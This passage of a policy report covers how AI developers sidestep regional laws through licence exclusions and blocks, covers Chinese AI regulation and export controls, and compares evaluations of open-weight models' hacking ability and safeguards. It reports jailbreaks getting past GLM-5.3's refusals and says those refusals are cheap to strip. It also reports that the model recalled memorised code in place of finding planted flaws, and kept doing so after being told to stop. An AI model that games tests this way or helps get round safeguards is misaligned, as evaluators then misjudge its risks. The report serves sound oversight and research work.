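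Meta did not name a law in the clause or in its explanation. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributed the restriction to concerns about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. This explanation fits the timing. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and in July Meta told Axios it would withhold multimodal models because European regulation was too unpredictable. Meta did not exclude the UK, which has almost the same privacy law, so it may have been more worried about how EU regulators would act than about the wording of the GDPR.

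The AI Act's safety duties were probably not the reason. Meta's published figures imply that neither Llama 4 model took much more than 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, has excluded more places and more kinds of use. Tencent (2025) released an image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0, under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. People elsewhere may not distribute the model in those places, or use or display its output there. Under these terms, an advertising agency in Brazil could not put a picture it made with the model on a poster in Paris.

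Tencent's licence doesn't name a law either. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan quotes the same exclusion from the licence of a video model that Tencent released on 3 December 2024. The EU had adopted the AI Act by then, but the UK had no frontier AI law and South Korea's parliament did not pass its AI framework law until later that month. All three places had strict privacy laws, so privacy is a plausible reason for the exclusion. Tencent may also have been guarding against future AI rules.

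Tencent placed geographical restrictions on the April 2026 preview of its newest language model, Hy3, but removed them for the full release in July, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. Hy3 now has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use the model in any country. In August Tencent (2026) announced wider international access to the model, including through its South Korean partner Cafe24, an e-commerce company.

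Tencent described the licence as part of its commitment to openness. It also had commercial reasons, since VentureBeat reports that the restrictions had hindered adoption and Tencent was trying to sell cloud services abroad. Entering the EU probably added little legal burden, because Tencent has few duties under the AI Act if Hy3 qualifies for the open-source exemption and is below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Hy3 uses 21 billion parameters at a time, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Tencent would have had to train it on about 79 trillion tokens to pass the threshold, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

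Civitai, an American website where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make with them, blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025 and named the Online Safety Act as the reason. *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, a thread on a privacy forum, reproduces the notice that British visitors saw. Civitai complained of biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and said it had looked into complying but found it unfeasible.

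The notice overstates the burden of age checks. The Act requires effective age checks for pornography, but Ofcom accepts several non-biometric methods, such as credit card checks. Civitai's complaint about the total cost is stronger, because a small company has to pay for risk assessments in every country that requires them.

Some users blamed the government for the block. Shakes Fist wrote in *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, on the technology site Slashdot, that the UK was blocking one of the world's largest AI resources, although Civitai had imposed the block itself.

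Other online services have since made the same choice. In September 2026 Ofcom began an enforcement programme for pornography and messaging services and contacted 25 that it considered high-risk. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that several agreed to use a tool that detects intimate images shared without consent, and several others blocked British users. None of the companies in these cases gave a rule on misuse safeguards as its reason.

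### When another company brings an excluded model into the EU

A model can reach the EU even if its developer does not release it there, because another company can build it into a product and sell that product there. The Commission did not address this situation in the working paper it published for consultation in 2025. It added a rule for it in the final guidelines, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

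The European Commission holds that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act, so it treats a model as placed on the market when a product containing it goes on sale there. The developer is normally the model's provider and must carry out the provider's duties. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company selling the product becomes the provider instead. The exclusion must also cover products that other companies intend to sell in the EU.

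Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights under a licence that, like Tencent's, excludes the EU. A software company in Singapore downloads the weights, uses them to build a customer-service assistant and sells it to a Dutch insurer. The sale places the model on the EU market. Because of the licence's exclusion, the Singapore company is the model's provider, even though it did not train the model.

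The model is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the Singapore company takes on the full set of duties, including publishing a summary of training data it has probably never seen. If its annual turnover is €20 million, the maximum fine of €15 million would be three-quarters of its turnover. The laboratory could also sue the company for breaking the licence.

The Singapore company is far more exposed than it would be if it had only retrained a model that the laboratory offered in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains a model becomes its provider if the retraining used more than a third of the original compute, which here would be 10^25 operations. Even then, its duties cover only its changes. The guidelines set no such limit for a company that becomes the provider because the developer excluded the EU.

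A small company probably cannot meet these duties and would do better to use another model. The rule may therefore work mainly by discouraging companies with European customers from building on excluded models. The Commission can enforce it more easily against such a company than against the laboratory, because the company has European revenue to lose.

The outcome could change if the laboratory used Meta's licence terms, which would allow the Singapore company to sell its assistant in the EU. The laboratory would then not have excluded the EU market completely, so on the Commission's reading it would remain the provider. By the same reasoning, Meta's clause probably does not relieve Meta of its duties for Llama 4 once another company sells a product containing the model in the EU. Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 4 because it released the model before the duties took effect.

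The result is less clear if the Dutch insurer ignores the licence and downloads the weights itself. The Commission's rule on exclusions deals with a model that first reaches the other company outside the EU. The laboratory could argue that it never offered the weights to anyone in the EU, since the licence forbade their use there. The Commission could reply that a developer supplies a model to the EU by leaving the files where people in the EU can download them. A download block like Meta's would strengthen the laboratory's case.

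Some lawyers already recommend excluding the EU. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025) advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to make sure their contracts exclude use in the EU.

### Whether withholding ends the developer's duties

The effect of withholding a model from a place depends on which ties to that place bring a developer under its law. The table gives the probable result for a developer based elsewhere.

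| Law | Blocking the region from a hosted service | Excluding the region in a licence for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Avoids the duties unless the model enters the EU another way | Can move the duties to a company that sells a product containing the model |
| UK Online Safety Act | Avoids the duties if the block works | Makes little difference, because the Act covers online services |
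| California's SB 53 | Removes the most obvious link with the state | Weakens the state's case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Removes the most obvious link with the state | May fail, because the model could still operate in the state |

In the EU, some internal uses of a model also count as placing it on the market. A company that blocks Europeans from using its chatbot could therefore still have duties if it uses the same model to decide which Europeans can open an account.

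A separate part of the Act applies to AI systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. This may be why Tencent's licence restricts output as well as the model. Meta's licence does not restrict output, and Europeans are free to use products whose answers come from Llama.

Read literally, New York's act applies to any frontier model operating in the state. A foreign developer that blocks New Yorkers from its website could therefore still have duties if a Manhattan bank ran the developer's published weights in breach of the licence. The Commission's rule would move the duties to the bank in a similar case, but New York's act has no equivalent.

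A court might hesitate to hold a company responsible for something its licence expressly forbade. Excluding New York in the licence would also help the company argue that it had not directed its activity there. The licence may therefore be more useful for contesting a New York court's jurisdiction over the developer than for taking its model outside the statute.

Withholding models or blocking regions doesn't help a developer stay outside California's rules if it trains its models there. OpenAI would still be developing frontier models in California even if it refused every customer in the state.

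### How far blocks reduce use

The best public evidence on location blocks concerns a suicide forum, not an AI service. Ofcom (2026) announced in July that the forum, which is based abroad, had blocked access for the "vast majority" of people in the UK, but did not give a percentage. It concluded that any further changes would affect users worldwide, which was beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and that it no longer had legal grounds to seek a court order blocking the site.

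A service that blocks the UK avoids the Act's duties only while the block works, and Ofcom still checks that such blocks remain in place. Ofcom (2025) said that sites restricting British users would stay on its watchlist, and in 2026 it was discussing stronger enforcement powers with the government.

A block can stop most people but still fail to stop the few who pose the greatest risk of misuse. Most visitors give up when a site blocks them, but someone determined to use a particular model is more likely to keep trying or find another source.

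Licence exclusions depend on people obeying them. Arunderan, who lives in the EU, asked whether it was safe to publish or sell videos made with Tencent's model, having heard a rumour that a well-known AI video maker had taken down a video made with it because of the licence. This is weak evidence from one user, but it suggests that an exclusion can deter careful people. Tencent's model files remain easy to find. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page links to the weights of a Tencent language model on Hugging Face and lists its licence as the Hunyuan community licence.

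Misuse also crosses borders, so even a perfect block on UK users would stop only the potential attackers who live there. If 4% of a service's users live in the UK and a block stops 95% of them, the service has 3.8% fewer users worldwide. British children may be much better protected from pornography on the site, but a criminal planning to attack a British hospital's network can use the service from any other country.

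### Compliance or avoidance

There is a good case that withholding shows the law is working as intended. A car maker that does not meet European safety standards cannot sell its cars in Europe, and its absence is not usually seen as a loophole. If Civitai cannot meet the UK's rules on pornography and illegal content, then by Parliament's standard the UK is better off without the site. A launch that comes five months late but meets the rules is also a success for the regulator, though the wait may annoy users.

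This comparison works best when the harm falls on the people who use the product or whose data it contains. A European driver is safer if the unsafe car stays in another country. But European hospitals are hardly safer from cyberattacks if a developer publishes a capable hacking model under a licence that excludes Europe, because the attacker may live elsewhere and is unlikely to respect the licence.

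Excluding the EU can also weaken oversight. The AI Office can demand information from a model's provider, but a developer that has successfully excluded the EU is no longer the provider. That developer does not have to notify the Commission before training a systemic-risk model or reduce the risks before publishing the weights. If a product maker in Singapore becomes the provider, it can add a filter to its own product but cannot do anything about copies of the model that others have already downloaded.

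Regional restrictions mostly exclude people who follow the rules. Meta's terms let an American company build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in Germany, but bar a German competitor from building the same product. Tencent's terms, taken literally, also forbid researchers in the EU and UK from testing the safeguards of its older models, even though those models could be used against people there.

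Regulators may lose influence as well. Developers that give their weights away and earn little in Europe lose the least by leaving, and people in Europe can still get their models after they leave. Tencent's reversal suggests that a company can change its decision when it wants foreign customers.

The Commission could make avoidance harder by accepting an exclusion as clear and unequivocal only if the developer also blocks downloads from the EU. A developer could then no longer escape the safety duties just by adding a sentence to its licence. But the extra condition would be easy to meet, and people could still bring copies into the EU from elsewhere.

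## What Chinese law requires of models released abroad

A Chinese laboratory that publishes model weights for the rest of the world has few legal duties at home to prevent their misuse. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, and contain some duties that the Western safeguard laws lack. But they apply to services for people in mainland China and deal mainly with political and social content.

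### Duties toward users in China

China's main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It covers anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through an API. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism, as well as obscenity and false information. Article 12 requires labels on generated images and video. Since September 2025, separate rules have also required hidden markers in the files.

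Article 14 is the provision closest to a misuse safeguard. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must take measures such as warning the user or cutting off access, and must keep records and report to the authorities. California and New York do not require this of their developers.

Under Article 17, the provider of a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register the service's algorithms. In practice, this applies to any popular chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

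The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, sets basic safety requirements for these services. An earlier version, from February 2024, called for testing a service on at least 300 questions it ought to refuse, and the service had to refuse at least 95% of them. Neither the EU nor the American states set a refusal rate. But a 95% rate may not stop a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who asked 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer.

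Companies take the domestic rules seriously. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba switched off the customised agents in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular chatbots, before new rules on humanlike AI took effect, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Doubao's users were due to lose access to the related data three months later.

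*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) explains that the regulator can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court. In September, the regulator summoned seven Chinese developers after Anthropic accused them of secretly passing customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers. The investigation then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator was concerned that Chinese users' data might have reached an American company, not that anyone had misused a model.

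### Models offered only to people abroad

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services offered "to the public in the [mainland] PRC". It expressly excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory that sold access only to foreign customers would therefore have no duties under the Measures, even if its staff and servers were all in Beijing.

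DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all serve Chinese users too, and the Measures apply to those services. They don't apply to every copy of the models the services run on. Publishing weights is hard to describe as a service to the public, because the developer doesn't process anyone's requests. A company in Shanghai that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot becomes the provider and has to meet the duties. The Measures don't cover a company in São Paulo that builds one for Brazilians, or the developer whose weights it uses.

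The domestic rules still influence what foreigners download. Developers usually train one model for both markets, so a model trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects will avoid them abroad too. People with the weights can undo this training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China.

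The filters around a Chinese chatbot don't come with the model's weights. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024. It said R1 was safer when combined with the company's risk control system, which isn't included in the download.

One older rule in Chinese cybersecurity law could apply to published weights. It forbids supplying programs or tools specifically intended for breaking into networks or stealing data. It would cover a model retrained for hacking and advertised for that purpose, but like the British offence of supplying hacking tools, it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

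### Content rules and catastrophic misuse

The 2024 safety requirements listed 31 risks for developers to test for, covering prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The list had no category for biological weapons or cyberattacks. A separate passage directed providers to pay attention to the danger of people using AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for this.

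California's law leaves out most of the 31 risks and focuses on incidents that cause mass casualties or enormous damage. The Chinese and Californian rules overlap on terrorism, since a bomb-making manual is prohibited content in China and could also help someone cause a catastrophe.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that the Chinese authorities still focused on information security and content rather than catastrophic misuse. Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as legal compliance, not as a research priority. If that is right, they have little reason to test for dangers that the law doesn't mention.

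Official guidance has moved closer to Western concerns. In September 2024 a standards committee that works with the internet regulator published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, followed by a second version a year later. The second version warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that open models can pass their flaws on to products built from them and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The framework has no penalties, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

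China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 and is the first version to mention AI. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but it doesn't require developers to test a model before publishing it. Longterm Wiki puts the maximum fine under the amended law at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

Three more measures followed in July 2026, on AI ethics, agents and humanlike chatbots. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes them as a move from broad principles toward detailed, risk-based rules that share the aim of preventing AI from harming, deceiving or exploiting people. The rules on humanlike chatbots, for instance, cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction. They protect the users of those services, unlike misuse safeguards, which protect other people from harm by users.

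### Voluntary commitments

Some Chinese developers have promised more than the law requires. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Signatories agreed to set a threshold for intolerable severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. They were also supposed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. None of the three Chinese companies met that deadline, although most of the other signatories did.

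In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks and be more open about their safety work. The commitments had no numerical thresholds, so it is hard to tell whether a company has broken them. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper and risk policy are evidence of some progress, but the company can still keep its full safety analyses private.

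### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a Chinese developer holding back an open-weight model came in August 2026, when Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks to publish the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model, in environments Z.ai controlled.

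Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, and on the company's own tests it performed nearly as well as the best American models. Z.ai presented the release as helpful to defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

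This argument has some merit. Hugging Face had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, after safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping. A defender analysing an attack may ask the same questions as an attacker, and an open-weight model lets the defender work without a company's permission.

But two weeks is a short time to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero security team normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it publishes the details. Even after a maker releases a fix, many organisations take months to install it. The delay could help the partners who had early access, but most people exposed to the flaws would not be ready by the time attackers could download the model.

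The extra safety work also had limited value after release, because people could remove any refusals Z.ai had added during the two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

The episode still shows that an open-weight developer can release a model in stages, as companies with closed models do. Z.ai could have waited longer, or made publication depend on a test result instead of a date. But rivals were releasing strong models every few weeks, which put it under commercial pressure not to delay. A legal requirement that applied to all of them would reduce that pressure.

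### The export controls proposed in October 2026

China's most important step on models sent abroad came through trade law. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the Ministry of Commerce's notice (商务部, 2026), 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment.

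The ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons. In a question-and-answer statement published the same day, its spokesperson said that AI able to generate and modify malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained it. The draft would prohibit exports of this technology, but only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

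Other items have more to do with protecting national assets. The prohibited technologies listed in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) include models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence or core government work.

For large models, Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out three tests from the draft. The core technology of a model is restricted if the model meets any one of them:

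- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first test uses the same threshold as California's law, 10^26 operations, but the other two cover models that California's law does not. Kimi K3 falls well short of that threshold but easily meets the second test with 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the world's top ten. China has proposed the kind of capability test that the American states lack, although for a different purpose.

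The exemptions remove most of the controls' effect on open-weight models, because the controls don't cover technology that a company has already published as open source or in an academic paper. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Pro would face no real restriction. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is also above 2 trillion parameters, would not benefit because Baidu has kept it closed.

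A developer that wants to publish restricted technology for the first time would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant one automatically, almost as soon as the developer applies. Chinese trade law bans all exports of technology classed as prohibited, so a company presumably could not publish a system built to write and disguise malware. It is less clear what would happen to a general-purpose model that was good at this.

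The table shows how the Interim Measures and the draft export controls would apply to a model that meets one of the three tests.

| How the developer supplies the model | Interim Measures | Draft export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or paid access for the public in China | Apply | Do not apply |
| Chatbot or paid access only for people abroad | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Weights already published | Do not apply to publication itself | Do not apply |
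| Weights published for the first time | Do not apply to publication itself | Automatic licence |
| Unpublished model on the developer's own cloud abroad, serving foreigners | Do not apply | Automatic licence possible |
| Unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Do not apply | Ordinary licence |

A criminal abroad could use a chatbot that neither the Interim Measures nor the draft covers. The developer could monitor that user, but neither set of rules would require it to.

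Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, including exports they had already begun. Registration applies to sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and takeovers by foreign owners. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must give details such as the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price, but a company that publishes weights cannot name everyone who will download them. The notice does not include safety tests among the main details.

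Registration can evidently be quick. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the notice, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Beijing had considered going further. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) recounts a July Reuters report that the authorities had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. For open-weight models, the October draft is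 much closer to the lenient end of that range of options.

### Whether Beijing could close the gap

The Chinese government has power over these developers that foreign regulators lack. That power extended to Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, even after it moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. Rong recounts that Chinese officials began an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the companies to cancel the deal. By August Manus was independent again.

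China also has its own reasons to prevent misuse. Criminals can use Chinese weights to attack hospitals in China as easily as hospitals abroad, and Chinese officials would be embarrassed if a Chinese model helped cause a disaster in another country. The research firm Trivium China (2026) interpreted a July 2026 speech by President Xi Jinping as a sign of tighter controls on new open-source models and the distribution of weights.

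At the same conference, however, Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Open models bring China influence. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin as arguing that countries using the models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

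Publishing weights also benefits developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that it lets a company short of chips use other firms' computers to spread its model. Moonshot could not meet the demand for Kimi K3 itself, so it had an obvious reason to let others run the model. A strict limit on open releases would hurt the companies that Beijing wants to succeed.

The October draft handles this conflict by giving officials more information while leaving open releases almost unrestricted. A fairly small change could turn it into a misuse rule. The ministry could grant the automatic licence only after a developer had tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, or had given Chinese hospitals and software makers time to prepare. Officials could then act before publication, which is also the aim of the EU's notification duty.

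Chinese officials may prefer to use licences for strategic advantage. They could keep a model at home because it is valuable and allow a less advanced one to be released abroad without safeguards. Keeping the best models at home would still make misuse harder, because attackers could download only weaker weights. But it would prevent foreign institutes such as AISI from testing those models, and European companies would lose a cheap alternative to American suppliers.

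Chinese regulation could close much of the gap for future models, but the measures proposed so far would not. Regulation could do nothing about weights that people already have. A laboratory outside China could also publish a model of similar ability, which gives Beijing one reason to want other governments to accept the same limits.

### Talks with the United States and other countries

The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) links the AI talks to Xi's visit to the United States and to a wider deal that lowered tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

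An incident channel could help if, for example, a Chinese model took part in an attack on an American power company, but it does not commit either country to a minimum level of safeguards. The talks also depend on a fragile trade truce. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society, quoted in the same report, warned that Washington might respond to the October proposals with its own restrictions.

In July 2026, China also launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to offer developing countries an alternative to Western-led bodies. The commerce ministry has promised members easier access to Chinese AI technology. It could make that access depend on common safety tests, but so far it has emphasised sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop AI. Trivium China doubts that the organisation will gain much influence, given China's mixed record with similar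 bodies.

An agreement on open-weight models would be easier to verify than most arms control agreements. Either country could download a published model and test whether it met the agreed standard, without needing access to a secret site. By then the weights would be public, so a violation found this way could not be undone.

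## How safeguards compare in government and laboratory tests

EU and US state laws specify little about how well a model's safeguards must work. Tests therefore provide the best evidence on whether models from developers outside the rules are easier to misuse. Most of these tests have dealt with hacking.

Testers measure capability and safeguards separately. They usually test an American model's capability without the filters that normally screen questions and answers, and turn the filters back on to test its safeguards. A high capability score for an American model therefore doesn't mean that a member of the public could get the same help from it.

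### GLM-5.2

In a July 2026 assessment, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and the cyber ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

CAISI makes these comparisons with a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a capability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

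p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then finds the scores that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that took different tests. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. A single score can hide uneven skills. GLM-5.2 came close to the best American models in mathematics but fell far behind them at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

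CAISI measured that skill with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running an attacker's code. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The safeguard results depended on how testers framed the request. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly criminal purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, though the two sets of requests may not be equally hard to refuse.

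GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a criminal purpose. An attacker could therefore get help by not mentioning a criminal purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. So a detailed but wrong answer would count against the safeguards even though it might be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

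CAISI tested the American models through cloud services with their filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, as anyone who downloaded the weights could. The results may therefore not apply to Z.ai's paid service. They also understate what a skilled attacker could get from the weights, since CAISI did not try altering the model to remove its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, would take only a few thousand dollars of computing.

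### AISI's estimate of the lag and the test of Kimi K3

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, which each model could attempt five times. Eight of the tasks were at expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

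The other test was a set of simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On the main network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skills or because they could not sustain a long plan. It also thought its results slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had not tuned its methods for them.

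On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not block exploit-writing either. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had earlier measured GLM-5.2 at 21%, so scores can vary by a few points between evaluations.

K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running an attacker's code, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20. K3's result doesn't rule out occasional success, because a model that succeeded 7% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing on all 41.

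On the simulated corporate network, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps, K3 averaged 17, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The two best closed models completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it once.

The testers turned off the American models' filters for these comparisons. The joint assessment did not measure how far those models go with the filters on, which is what an attacker would need to know. If the filters stopped an American model at step 5, for example, K3 would be more useful to the attacker even though it is less capable.

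### GLM-5.3

In August, before the delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios noted that this was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are included with the weights.

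CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. Anthropic's researchers reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as could Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of this ability.

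Anthropic counted 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts (12%) for GLM-5.3 and 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). A difference of six could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and legislators see open-weight models as dangerous. It also chose the attacks and tested its own products against them. CAISI independently found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports the claim about capability. The 64% to 100% range and the comparison with Claude are Anthropic's own results. Simple techniques failed against Claude, but more sophisticated ones might still work.

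Two later evaluations by other organisations also found strong hacking abilities. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, in an evaluation published on 30 October (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

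Irregular also found that remembered code may inflate some capability scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had recalled the original code, so it could compare the two versions instead of working out what was wrong. When the researchers told it not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models also use remembered code, so their scores may be inflated too, and the ranking may not change much.

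The table gives the lag that each evaluation implies.

| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
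| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |

The last result is the most surprising. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April. If Anthropic is right, GLM-5.3 matched it at writing exploits by the end of August. Open-weight models may be further behind in long attacks. Irregular had first seen results like GLM-5.3's in a closed model, GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier.

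### Chinese origin and open weights

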